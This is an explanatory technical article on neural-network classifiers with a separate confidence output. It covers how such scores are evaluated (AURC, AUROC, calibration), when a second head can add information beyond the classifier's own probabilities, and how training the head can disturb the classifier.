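# Neural networks with a class output and a separate confidence output

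## What a separate confidence output is and how its quality is measured

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Some classifiers have a second output, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the prediction is to be right. A hospital could use that number to send doubtful scans to a radiologist and rely on the software's predictions for the rest.

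The two outputs usually share most of the network. The layers that turn the input x into a list of features h are called the backbone. The prediction head, which is the last layer or two on top of the backbone, computes one raw score, or logit, per class. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The confidence head also starts from features, but it computes a single raw score z and maps it to the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) attached the confidence branch just after the network's second-to-last layer, so both branches received the same h. Their confidence branch consisted of one or more fully connected layers and added very little computation.

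The way the two outputs are calculated does not require them to agree, so a network can give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and report a confidence of 0.3. The meaning of the confidence output depends entirely on how the designer trains it. The most direct training target is the correctness label, which is 1 if the predicted class is right and 0 if it is wrong. This label depends on both the input and the classifier, so retraining the classifier may change the label for the same photograph from 0 to 1.

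### Why the largest class probability may not be enough

The prediction head already supplies a confidence score, its largest class probability, also called the softmax response. Adding a second head requires a reason to distrust this score, and *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives several. A classifier of handwritten digits had an average softmax response of 91% on random noise and 86% on real digits that it misclassified. On misclassified photographs, the average was 80% for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and 66% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

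The exponential in softmax is part of the cause. If nine of ten logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, softmax gives the tenth class a probability of 0.69; if the tenth is 5, the probability is 0.94. A modest change in the features can therefore produce near-certainty. The probabilities must also add up to one even when the input belongs to none of the classes. Roughly equal probabilities would signal this, but softmax rarely produces them. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) adds the simpler objection that the score is by construction the largest probability, so it tends to be high for wrong answers as well as right ones.

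These problems count against reading the softmax response as a probability, but much less against using it to rank predictions. In the same experiments, a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher softmax response than a randomly chosen wrong one about 97% of the time on digits and 87% of the time on CIFAR-100. The softmax response is therefore a strong baseline for a confidence head to beat. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, a large comparison by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), no published alternative beat it in every setting.

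### From the reject option to learned heads

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer predates deep learning. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow treated reading damaged print as a problem in statistical decision theory and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. The rule usually associated with Chow's 1970 paper assigns a penalty to abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for an abstention, the best policy is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds 0.8, because below that the expected penalty for answering is more than 0.2.

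Chow's rule requires the designer to specify how bad an abstention is relative to an error, which is hard when the two are measured in different units. The designer can instead cap the error rate and answer as many inputs as possible, or fix the share of inputs to answer and minimise the errors among them. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of policy, which is to rank inputs by expected risk, answer those below a cutoff, and decide at random, with a set probability, whether to answer any exactly on it. A score can therefore be optimal without being a true probability, as long as it ranks the inputs correctly.

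*OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters* (Geist and Wilkinson, 1992) describes a conference at which more than 25 organisations submitted their character readers' answers to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most entries included a file with one confidence value per image, and scoring used only the order of these values.

Speech recognition researchers added a learned estimator. In *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues (1997) defined confidence as the probability that a recognised word is correct, and trained a separate small network on labels of 0 and 1 to estimate it. The network used thirteen hand-picked features, including acoustic scores, language-model scores and the number of phones in the word. On telephone speech, labelling every recognised word correct would have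 been wrong 48.9% of the time. Thresholding the network's output at 0.5 reduced this error rate to 27.7%. Researchers applied the approach to machine translation a few years later. In *Confidence estimation for machine translation*, Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2004) had to propose several definitions of a "correct" translation before they could estimate confidence.

DeVries and Taylor's 2018 branch takes the classifier's learned features as input, whereas the 1997 network used a list of features written by an engineer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained a head that controls whether the network answers, and Corbière and colleagues built a confidence network on top of an already trained classifier. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call a rejector "dependent" if it works from the predictor's output or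 internals, and "integrated" if the two form one model and influence each other during learning. A confidence head is integrated if its training signal reaches the backbone, and dependent otherwise.

### Measuring the order of the scores

The rows below list five predictions sorted by confidence. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Each row shows both quantities for a system that answers that row's input and every input above it.

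| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 0 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | right | 80% | 1/4 |
| 0.40 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

At 60% coverage the system gives three answers, one wrong, so the selective risk is 1/3. Lowering coverage can increase the risk. Here, going from 80% to 60% raises it from 1/4 to 1/3 because the system drops a correct answer.

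Two common summaries, unlike a single point on this curve, do not depend on the cutoff. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Three right and two wrong predictions make six right-wrong pairs. The wrong prediction scores higher in only one of them (0.80 against 0.60), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

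AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average of the last column: (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5)/5, or about 0.197. A lower value is better. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) proposed AURC as a measure of confidence scores in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random.

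AURC penalises confident errors far more heavily than AUROC, which counts all pairs equally. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rewrites AURC as a weighted sum over the errors, with larger weights for errors ranked as more confident. In a set of five predictions, an error ranked last has a weight of 1/5. An error ranked first has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, about 2.28, because it stays in the accepted set at every coverage level.

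Published values need care because the area depends on how it is computed. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the coverage range. For the five predictions, this gives 0.196, compared with 0.157 without the division. The area can also change with the order of predictions that have tied scores, so *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over all orders within each tied group.

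A larger difficulty in comparing AURC across classifiers is that it depends on both how often the classifier errs and how well the score sorts the errors. With two errors in five predictions, even a perfect ordering has an AURC of (1/4 + 2/5)/5 = 0.13. Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum to get the excess AURC, which is about 0.067 here. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) also divides the excess by the difference between the expected AURC of a random ordering and the minimum. A random ordering here has an expected AURC of 0.4, so the normalised value is 0.067/(0.4 − 0.13), or about 0.25, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance.

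Measures that strip out the classifier's accuracy can improve when the system gets worse. If a designer deliberately makes the fourth prediction, which has confidence 0.60, wrong, then every right answer outranks every wrong one. AUROC rises from 5/6 to 1 and the excess AURC falls to zero, while plain AURC worsens from 0.197 to 0.287. Something close to this happened at the 1992 conference. Geist and Wilkinson found one system with unusually efficient rejection, and 90% of the answers it rejected were deliberate errors, for which the entrant had submitted an illegal character.

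Jaeger and colleagues point out that any confidence method that alters the classifier also alters the set of errors it is tested on detecting. Training a second head together with the backbone has this effect, even if nobody intends it. AUROC is a fair way to compare two confidence scores for the same fixed predictions. When the predictions differ, AURC and accuracy should be reported alongside it.

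### Order and calibration

None of these measures depends on whether a score of 0.8 means 80%. That property is calibration: among all answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be right. Two measures of it are common, and *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) uses both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the correctness label. The expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins. (The Brier score also rewards good sorting to some extent, so it is not a pure measure of calibration.)

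The five predictions show that ordering and calibration are separate properties of confidence scores. Squaring or halving every score keeps the order, so the first three rows below have the same selective risk, AUROC and AURC. The last row replaces every score with 0.60, the classifier's actual accuracy.

| Scores | Mean score | Brier score | Selective risk at 60% coverage | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
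| original | 0.73 | 0.195 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 0.197 |
| squared | 0.57 | 0.178 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 0.197 |
| halved | 0.37 | 0.254 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 0.197 |
| all 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 2/5 (expected) | 1/2 | 0.400 |

The original scores are on average higher than the accuracy of 0.60. Squaring them happens to bring the average close to it, while halving them makes them far too low. The constant score is perfectly calibrated on this set but useless for choosing which answers to keep. It still has a better Brier score than the halved scores, which rank the answers well.

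If a score sorts well but has the wrong scale, a designer can often fit a correction afterwards with a modest set of labelled examples, but no order-preserving correction can fix the ordering of a score that sorts badly. Changing the scale also means changing the cutoff, because a threshold of 0.7 accepts three of the original scores but only two of the squared ones.

The invariance also requires the rescaling to keep different scores distinct. *Beyond ECE* (2026) notes that it fails when a calibration method creates ties. Rounding can create ties too. Jaeger and colleagues found that softmax in standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded many very high probabilities to exactly 1. For one accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, this reduced the AUROC of the softmax response from 94.9% to 85.9%, and 64-bit arithmetic restored it. If a confidence head seems to beat the softmax response by a few points, the difference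 may be due only to rounding.

### Three jobs for one number

People use confidence scores for three purposes, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. One purpose is to catch errors on familiar inputs. These errors usually come from ambiguity, as with a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that more training data may not help, because the classes themselves may overlap in the available features. AUROC and AURC on ordinary test data directly measure how well a score catches these errors.

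A confidence output must be calibrated if its values are used as probabilities. Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for rejecting a case uses them this way, and so does a doctor who reads "0.8" on a screen. A system that only sends the least certain tenth of its cases to a human doesn't need calibration, because it only uses the values to rank cases.

The remaining job is to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data. DeVries and Taylor tested their branch mainly on this, by checking whether it gave lower scores to images from other datasets than to images from CIFAR-10 or from a set of house numbers. This test does not measure how well the branch detects wrong answers, and detecting wrong answers can conflict with detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. A photograph of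 a house number is out-of-distribution and any answer to it is wrong, so a low score suits both purposes. An ape of an unfamiliar breed is also out-of-distribution, but the classifier may well label it "ape", which is correct. An error detector should then give a high score, and an out-of-distribution detector a low one.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) addresses this problem by using two scores, each with its own threshold. Its version of AURC takes the best pair of thresholds at every coverage level. Adding a second score therefore can't make the result worse, even if that score is pure noise, so a small gain on this measure is weak evidence that the second score is useful. A fairer test would choose the thresholds on one set of data and measure the errors on another.

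## Deciding whether a second head can know more than the classifier

The prediction head and the confidence head usually start from the same features. If those features indicate that an answer is doubtful, the prediction head could in principle use them to give a less extreme probability. A confidence head can add information to the classifier's output only if something keeps the prediction head from doing this. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) worked out the theory for two-class classifiers in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*

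### The loss implied by the classifier's own probability

The theory replaces the correctness label with a loss, which measures how far a probability was from the outcome. Let p be the probability the classifier assigns to "yes", and let y be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The squared loss is (y − p)². If p is accurate, the average loss is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is the classifier's self-estimate, and computing it requires no training or second head. For the correctness label, the self-estimate is the softmax response, which equals the chance of being right when the probabilities are accurate.

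A loss predictor is any function trained to forecast the loss on each input. Its advantage is the average squared error of the self-estimate minus the average squared error of the loss predictor. A positive advantage means the loss predictor forecasts the loss better than the self-estimate, which comes from the classifier's own probability.

A classifier might give every loan applicant a 0.8 probability of repaying. The applicants come from two equally large groups, A and B, whose true repayment rates are 0.95 and 0.65. Since 80% repay overall, the classifier is calibrated. Its estimate of its own expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for everyone, which is correct on average but wrong for each group.

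| | Repayment rate | Classifier's output | Self-estimate | True average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Group B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Group A, corrected | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Group B, corrected | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |

A loss predictor that receives the group can output 0.07 for one group and 0.25 for the other. Each differs from the self-estimate by 0.09, so the advantage is 0.09², or 0.0081, which is only 14% of the self-estimate's squared error of 0.0576. The rest of that error is due to chance, because the group doesn't determine whether a particular applicant repays.

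The same forecasts are enough to correct the classifier. For a fixed output p, the average loss L is linear in the true rate, with slope 1 − 2p, so the true rate is p + (L − p(1 − p))/(1 − 2p). For group A this gives 0.8 + (−0.09)/(−0.6) = 0.95, and for group B it gives 0.65. Once the classifier outputs these values, its average loss falls from 0.16 to 0.1375, its self-estimates are right for both groups, and the second head no longer adds any information.

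The corrected probabilities also rank the predictions by how likely they are to be correct. The classifier still predicts "yes" for everyone, so its accuracy stays at 80%. But a system that answers only half the cases can now choose group A and have a selective risk of 5%, compared with 20% for a random half. With two classes, the system should switch to the other answer when a reliable confidence is below 0.5.

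### Three levels of access

How much a loss predictor can achieve depends on what it receives. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- A prediction-only loss predictor receives p and nothing else. In the loan example it gets 0.8 for every applicant and can do no better than 0.16.
- An input-aware loss predictor also receives the input x, which here might include the group.
- A representation-aware loss predictor receives features as well, either from inside the classifier or from some other source.

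A confidence head attached to the backbone is representation-aware. The backbone computes its features h from x, so h can't contain information that x lacks, but the backbone can put the information in x into a form that a small head can use. For example, a single layer would struggle to recognise a blurred tumour from raw pixels, but might recognise one from the features of a network trained on scans.

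### Multicalibration and the theorem

Calibration requires that 80% of applicants with a score of 0.8 repay. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a chosen collection, so 80% of the applicants in group A with that score should repay, and likewise in group B. The formal definition is more general and replaces groups with functions c that give each input a weight between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is the largest value of |E[(y − p)c]| over all functions in the collection, where E is the average over inputs.

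For the loan classifier, a function that is 1 in group A and −1 in group B gives (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15, while a function that is 1 everywhere gives 0. So the classifier can pass or fail depending on which functions the auditor includes.

The theorem concerns a set F of loss predictors, for example all small networks of a certain size. Each f in F yields one weighting function, namely the difference between f and the self-estimate, multiplied by the slope 1 − 2p. (Other losses have other slopes.) With this collection of functions, Gollakota and colleagues proved that

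½ × (best advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage in F′),

where F′ is F enlarged with mixtures of its members and the self-estimate.

The left-hand inequality holds because a forecast can improve on the self-estimate only by moving in the direction of the self-estimate's errors. On average, these errors equal the classifier's error (the true rate minus p) multiplied by the slope. Any loss predictor that improves on the self-estimate therefore identifies inputs where the classifier's probabilities are too high or too low.

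The right-hand inequality is proved by construction. Suppose an auditor finds a function δ, with values between −1 and 1, whose average product with the self-estimate's errors is β. Adding βδ to the self-estimate produces a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². In the loan example, δ is −1 in group A and 1 in group B, and β is 0.09. The new predictor gives 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 for group A and 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 for group B, which are the true losses.

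Finding a useful loss predictor is thus about as hard as finding a multicalibration violation. But the guaranteed advantage is the square of the violation β, so a violation of 0.01 guarantees an advantage of 0.0001, which a test on a few thousand examples could easily miss. A designer who trains a loss predictor and sees no advantage therefore has good evidence against large violations but only weak evidence against small ones.

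### What this means for a network with two heads

If both heads receive the features h and the second head forecasts the loss better than the self-estimate does, then by the theorem h contains information that the prediction head does not use. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that the second head should have little or no advantage in a well-trained network of this kind, and that a large advantage is a reason to improve the classifier.

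The second head may still help during training. If its training signal reaches the backbone, it can change the features that both heads use, which might improve the classifier even if nobody uses the confidence output afterwards. This is a different reason for adding a head, and the right test is to compare the classifier's accuracy and calibration with and without the extra training signal.

A classifier can be poor even when no loss predictor has an advantage over its self-estimate. At p = 0.5, the slope 1 − 2p is zero and the squared loss is 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no. If a classifier outputs 0.5 for every applicant, its self-estimate is therefore exactly right, and no loss predictor can beat it, even if everyone in group A repays and nobody in group B does.

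The correctness label has no such flat point. If the system answers "yes" on ties, the label is 1 throughout group A and 0 throughout group B, so a head that receives the group as input can easily learn the difference. Correctness is therefore a more informative training target than the squared loss near 0.5.

### Experiments on loss prediction

Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on two public tabular datasets, one about credit defaults and the other about a bank's marketing calls. They defined 13 groups in one and 15 in the other by combining attributes such as occupation, education and gender. They trained six types of classifier: naive Bayes, support vector machines, random forests, logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks. For each classifier they trained four types of loss predictor, all input-aware. They defined the multicalibration error as the worst calibration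 error in any group.

Across the four types, loss predictors had larger advantages over classifiers with larger multicalibration errors. For decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes, the advantage was also larger in the groups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, the advantage was negligible, even within single groups.

The last result is discouraging for adding a confidence head to a neural network, and it fits with earlier work. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, found that models calibrated without any correction tend to be relatively multicalibrated too. But the networks in the loss-prediction experiments had three hidden layers and only two classes. The loss predictors were separate models that received the input and p, so the experiments didn't test heads that share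 a backbone. A second head could add much more to a large image classifier, which is often overconfident and may have hundreds of classes.

### How much of the problem is bad ordering

Even a head that beats the softmax response can remove only some of a system's errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, present an error budget for selective classifiers. At each coverage level, they measure how far a system's accuracy on the inputs it answers falls below the accuracy that a perfect ordering of the same predictions would give. They call this shortfall the selective classification gap, and its average over all coverage levels is the excess AURC.

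The budget attributes the gap to five causes:

- Label noise, meaning that the input doesn't determine the right answer.
- Approximation error, meaning that the classifier is too weak to learn the best available rule.
- Ranking error, meaning that the score puts predictions in the wrong order.
- Statistical noise from a finite evaluation set.
- Practical imperfections, mainly incomplete optimisation and a change in the kind of data after training.

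A confidence head directly affects the ranking error. In the loan example at 50% coverage, the original scores are all equal, so the system accepts a random half and is right 80% of the time. A perfect ordering would be right every time, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Using the group to rank people raises accuracy to 95%, which closes 15 points of the gap. The other 5 points come from people in group A who fail to repay, whom the data can't identify in advance.

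These 15 and 5 points add up to the gap, but the budget's formal terms add up to more. Rabanser and Papernot measure label noise among the cases the system currently accepts, which is 20 points here, so their bound is 15 + 20 = 35 points. The budget is therefore more useful for listing the causes of a gap than for dividing up a measured one.

Their experiments compare ways of scoring predictions on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant chosen on held-out data, which usually makes the probabilities less extreme. Self-adaptive training adds an "abstain" class and changes the labels of doubtful images during training. A deep ensemble averages five separately trained networks. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the study, gives these figures for a small convolutional network and for ResNet-18, a larger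 standard network. Lower is better in every column.

| Scoring method | Excess AURC, small network | Calibration error, small network | Excess AURC, ResNet-18 | Calibration error, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

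On the small network, temperature scaling almost eliminated the calibration error but didn't change the gap. With three or more classes, it can change how inputs rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. The first has the higher softmax response without scaling, 0.576 against 0.512, but dividing the logits by 3 reverses the order, to 0.411 against 0.428. Such swaps are too rare to help much. Reordering predictions can also make the ranking worse. Rabanser and Papernot warn against vector scaling, which learns a separate adjustment for each class, because earlier tests found that it consistently lowered AUROC.

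They conclude that closing the gap requires scores that use richer information, and they recommend ensembles and heads that read the network's features. The table supports the advice about ensembles better than the advice about heads, because it includes no confidence head on a fixed classifier. Self-adaptive training and ensembles change both the predictions and the scores. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 gives the largest improvement in the table, cutting the excess AURC from 0.086 to 0.033 with the plain softmax response. *Towards Better Selective Classification* similarly attributes the gains of learned selection heads to better-trained classifiers.

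Tests on Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight language models, also suggest that a confidence head may be unable to close much of the gap. Rabanser and Papernot measured confidence in answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by the softmax response on the first answer token. The excess AURC was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Some of that difference must come from the number of errors, because a classifier that is nearly always right has few errors to rank wrongly.

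### A trial before building the head

Rabanser and Papernot came closer to testing a confidence head when they used loss prediction as a diagnostic. They trained ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images. After each pass through the data, they fitted a small network on the other 20% to predict, from the classifier's 512 features, whether its answer was wrong. They then compared this network's squared error on test images with that of the classifier's self-estimate, which for this loss is 1 minus the softmax response.

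On CIFAR-10 the small network's advantage hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100 it grew considerably for ordinary classifiers, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed near its starting level for self-adaptive training and ensembles. On a dataset of 196 car models it grew further, and only the ensemble limited the growth. A second head therefore seems to have more to learn when the classes are numerous and similar. However, Rabanser and Papernot report the change in the advantage since the first pass, so a value near zero doesn't mean that the advantage itself was near zero.

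A designer can run the same trial with little effort before committing to a second head. The trial should compare the head with the softmax response after temperature scaling, since a head can beat an overconfident score on squared error just by outputting lower numbers. It should also compare their AUROC, which measures how well each score ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones. If the head still does better, the theory suggests trying to improve the classifier with the same features and labels before adopting the head.

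### When a head can still earn its place

Sometimes the head has information that the classifier lacked. For example, the file listing the loan applicant's group might arrive after the classifier has run. Gollakota and colleagues mention research that combines a model's predictions with expert opinions to improve medical test results, and other research that uses one model's features to examine another's failures. Fresh labels also add information. A network that has nearly memorised its training images makes few mistakes on them, so a head has little to learn from until someone supplies held-out images on which the classifier errs.

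In other cases nobody can retrain the classifier, perhaps because an outside company owns it or a regulator has approved it in its current form. With two classes, the head's output is equivalent to a corrected probability, so a head and a correction differ mainly in how they present the result. With a thousand classes, the head may be easier to train than a full correction. Both have to learn that the classifier tends to fail on a certain kind of photograph, but the correction also has to learn which of the other 999 classes should receive the probability.

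A separate confidence head is most clearly justified when the system's output doesn't come with a usable estimate of its own quality. Gollakota and colleagues cite the Segment Anything Model, which produces masks marking the pixels that belong to an object in an image. One of its modules predicts the quality of each mask, measured by intersection over union, which is the number of pixels shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the number in either. The module played a key part in the continual-learning process the developers used to train the model.

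The probabilities of individual pixels don't determine a mask's expected quality. Suppose the model marks 100 pixels of a hiker that certainly belong to the object, and leaves out 100 pixels of a backpack that each have a 0.4 probability of belonging. If the backpack pixels either all belong or all don't, the expected quality is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. If each pixel varied independently, about 40 would belong, and the quality would be about 100/140, or 0.71. The pixel probabilities are the same in both cases, so the model needs some other way to tell them apart. A head trained on the measured quality of past masks can learn that a backpack is included or excluded as a whole.

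## Choosing what the confidence head reads and which parameters it may change

A confidence head's input limits what the head can learn about an answer. The choice of which parameters the head's training may change determines whether adding the head also changes the classifier's predictions.

### What the head can read

The narrowest input is the list of class probabilities. In *CLCNet*, Yu and Horng (2022) built a confidence network that receives only these probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, which removes the class identities. To motivate this design, they compare the outputs (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.39, 0.01, 0, 0). Both have a softmax response (the largest probability) of 0.6, but they expect the second to be wrong more often because its runner-up is close.

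Like any prediction-only estimator, this network can help only where the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate. The gap between the top two probabilities is a much simpler score that also separates the two cases, since it is 0.5 in one and 0.21 in the other. A designer should compare the head with that gap as well as with the softmax response.

The main benefit of giving the head only the class probabilities is that it can be used with different classifiers. Yu and Horng trained theirs on one classifier's outputs for 50,000 photographs, then used it with other classifiers without retraining. They also used it to pass doubtful images from a small classifier to a large one. Together, the two classifiers were slightly more accurate than the large one alone and used about half as much computation on average. The drawback is that two images with the same probabilities always get the same confidence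 score, even if one is badly blurred.

A confidence head like DeVries and Taylor's reads the last-layer features. This takes little computation, since a one-layer head on ResNet-18's 512 features has only 513 parameters. But training a backbone to tell classes apart does little to preserve details that don't help with this, and those details may include signs of a poor image.

Earlier layers keep more of this detail, but using them requires more computation and more design choices. In *CUPID*, Xu and Fan (2026) attached an uncertainty module after the second, third or fourth stage of a ResNet-18 that classified medical images. The module estimated noise in the data better when it was closer to the output. They report that earlier positions helped it estimate the classifier's lack of knowledge, but they also describe strong results near the output, so the experiment doesn't give a simple rule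 for where to attach the module.

A head can also combine layers. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) uses small heads, designed for microcontrollers, to predict a layer's activations from those of the layer before it. A large prediction error suggests that the input is unusual. With heads at a middle layer and near the output, the detector wrongly flagged 34.6% of familiar images when it caught 95% of out-of-distribution images. A smaller version with one head near the output wrongly flagged 39.8%. The smaller version also compressed its input more heavily, so the extra layer may not explain the whole difference.

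The broadest option is to give the head the raw input as well. Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, does this in a network that separates an image into surface colour and lighting. The backbone reduces a 256 × 256 image to a 16 × 16 grid, which can lose highlights, fine textures and shadow edges, so Woo joins the original image to the backbone's features before they enter a two-layer uncertainty head. This adds little computation, but access to the pixels gives a head more chances to learn shortcuts, which are cues that predict correctness in the training data but have no bearing on whether a particular answer is right. For example, a head could learn to rely on a hospital's stamp in the corner of its scans.

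### Three paths for the training signal

Let θ be the backbone's parameters, w the prediction head's and v the confidence head's. If c is the confidence and t is its training target, the combined loss on one example is

L = L_class + λ L_conf(c, t).

The classification loss L_class is usually −log p_y, where p_y, the true class probability, is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. The weight λ sets how much the confidence loss counts.

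Training moves each parameter a small step against its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss grows as the parameter increases. The gradient of the confidence loss can follow three paths:

- The head path leads into v and teaches the head to estimate confidence.
- The feature path leads through the head's input into θ. If the head reads class probabilities, this path also passes through the prediction head and changes w.
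- The target path leads through t into w and θ, provided that t varies smoothly with the classifier's probabilities.

The target path is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that t is the probability the classifier gives the true class, the confidence loss is (c − t)² and λ is 1. On one training image, t is 0.9 but the confidence c is only 0.4, so the loss is 0.25. The derivative with respect to c is 2(0.4 − 0.9) = −1, so a training step raises the confidence, as intended. The derivative with respect to t is −2(0.4 − 0.9) = +1, so the same step also pushes the classifier to give the true class less probability.

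The classification loss pushes the other way, with a derivative of −1/0.9, or −1.11. The sum is −0.11, so the target path cancels 90% of the push towards the right answer. If the confidence stayed at 0.4, the true class probability would settle at about 0.935, where the two pushes balance. Normally the confidence rises and the gap closes, but the gap can persist if the head can't separate easy images from hard ones and gives them all a middling score.

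When the confidence is higher than the true class probability p_y, the target path raises p_y, which agrees with the classification loss. A more serious problem is that the path favours classifiers whose p_y is easy to predict, whether or not they classify well. For example, a ten-class classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a p_y of 0.1 on every image, so a head that always outputs 0.1 has a confidence loss of zero.

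The correctness label avoids this problem because it jumps between 0 and 1 and is flat everywhere else, so no gradient flows through it. Smooth targets such as p_y need a stop-gradient, an instruction that passes a value forward unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. The table shows which paths gradients can still follow when the target is smooth.

| Position of the stop-gradient | Head path | Feature path | Target path |
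|---|---|---|---|
| None | open | open | open |
| On the target | open | open | closed |
| On the head's input | open | closed | open |
| On both | open | closed | closed |

If gradients are blocked only at the confidence head's input, the confidence loss can still change the classifier through the target. If only the backbone is frozen, the loss can still change the prediction head through the target while that head is training.

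In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) train one uncertainty head to predict the size of the model's errors. They apply a stop-gradient to this target so that training can't lower the loss by changing the errors themselves. They also freeze the backbone and give each uncertainty head its own parameters. They warn that heads with isolated gradients can still produce outputs that are correlated with each other or carry no information.

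### When two losses pull on the same features

With the feature path open, the backbone receives the sum of two gradients, g_class and λg_conf. After a small step of size η, the classification loss falls by about

η(‖g_class‖² + λ g_class · g_conf).

The dot product is negative when a small gradient step on either loss would increase the other. If g_class is (0.1, 0) and g_conf is (−0.5, 0.3), the expression in brackets is 0.01 − 0.05λ. A weight of 0.1 halves the progress on classification, a weight of 0.2 stops it, and a larger weight makes the classifier worse. As a classifier fits its training images, g_class shrinks, so a weight harmless early in training can become harmful later.

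The confidence head also has to learn while its labels change. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) call this the moving target problem. Their uncertainty head predicts how far a robot's chosen action is from an expert's. They train and freeze the robot's control model before training the head, so the distance for each example stays fixed.

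The shortage of errors on memorised training images affects joint training too. *Surprisingly Simple Deep Confidence Prediction*, an anonymous 2018 conference submission, describes a classifier and a correctness head that share all but one hidden layer. It argues that joint training exposes the head to every mistake the classifier makes during training. But errors became rare as training went on, so the researchers saved the head's parameters early and kept training the classifier. The saved head had therefore learned from the mistakes of an earlier, weaker classifier. The submission also reports that joint training improved the main task, so the feature path can help that task as well as harm it.

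### Evidence from networks that predict a mean and a variance

The best-studied case of a second output disturbing the first comes from regression, where a network predicts a number. Some regression networks output a mean μ as the prediction and a variance σ² as its uncertainty. The standard loss, from the normal distribution, is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The gradient for the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so a high variance shrinks it. For example, one point might have an error of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, and another an error of 1 and a variance of 1. With ordinary squared error, the second point's gradient would be ten times as large as the first's, but with this loss it is only a tenth as large. The network can reduce the loss from a bad fit by raising the variance, which then makes the fit harder to improve.

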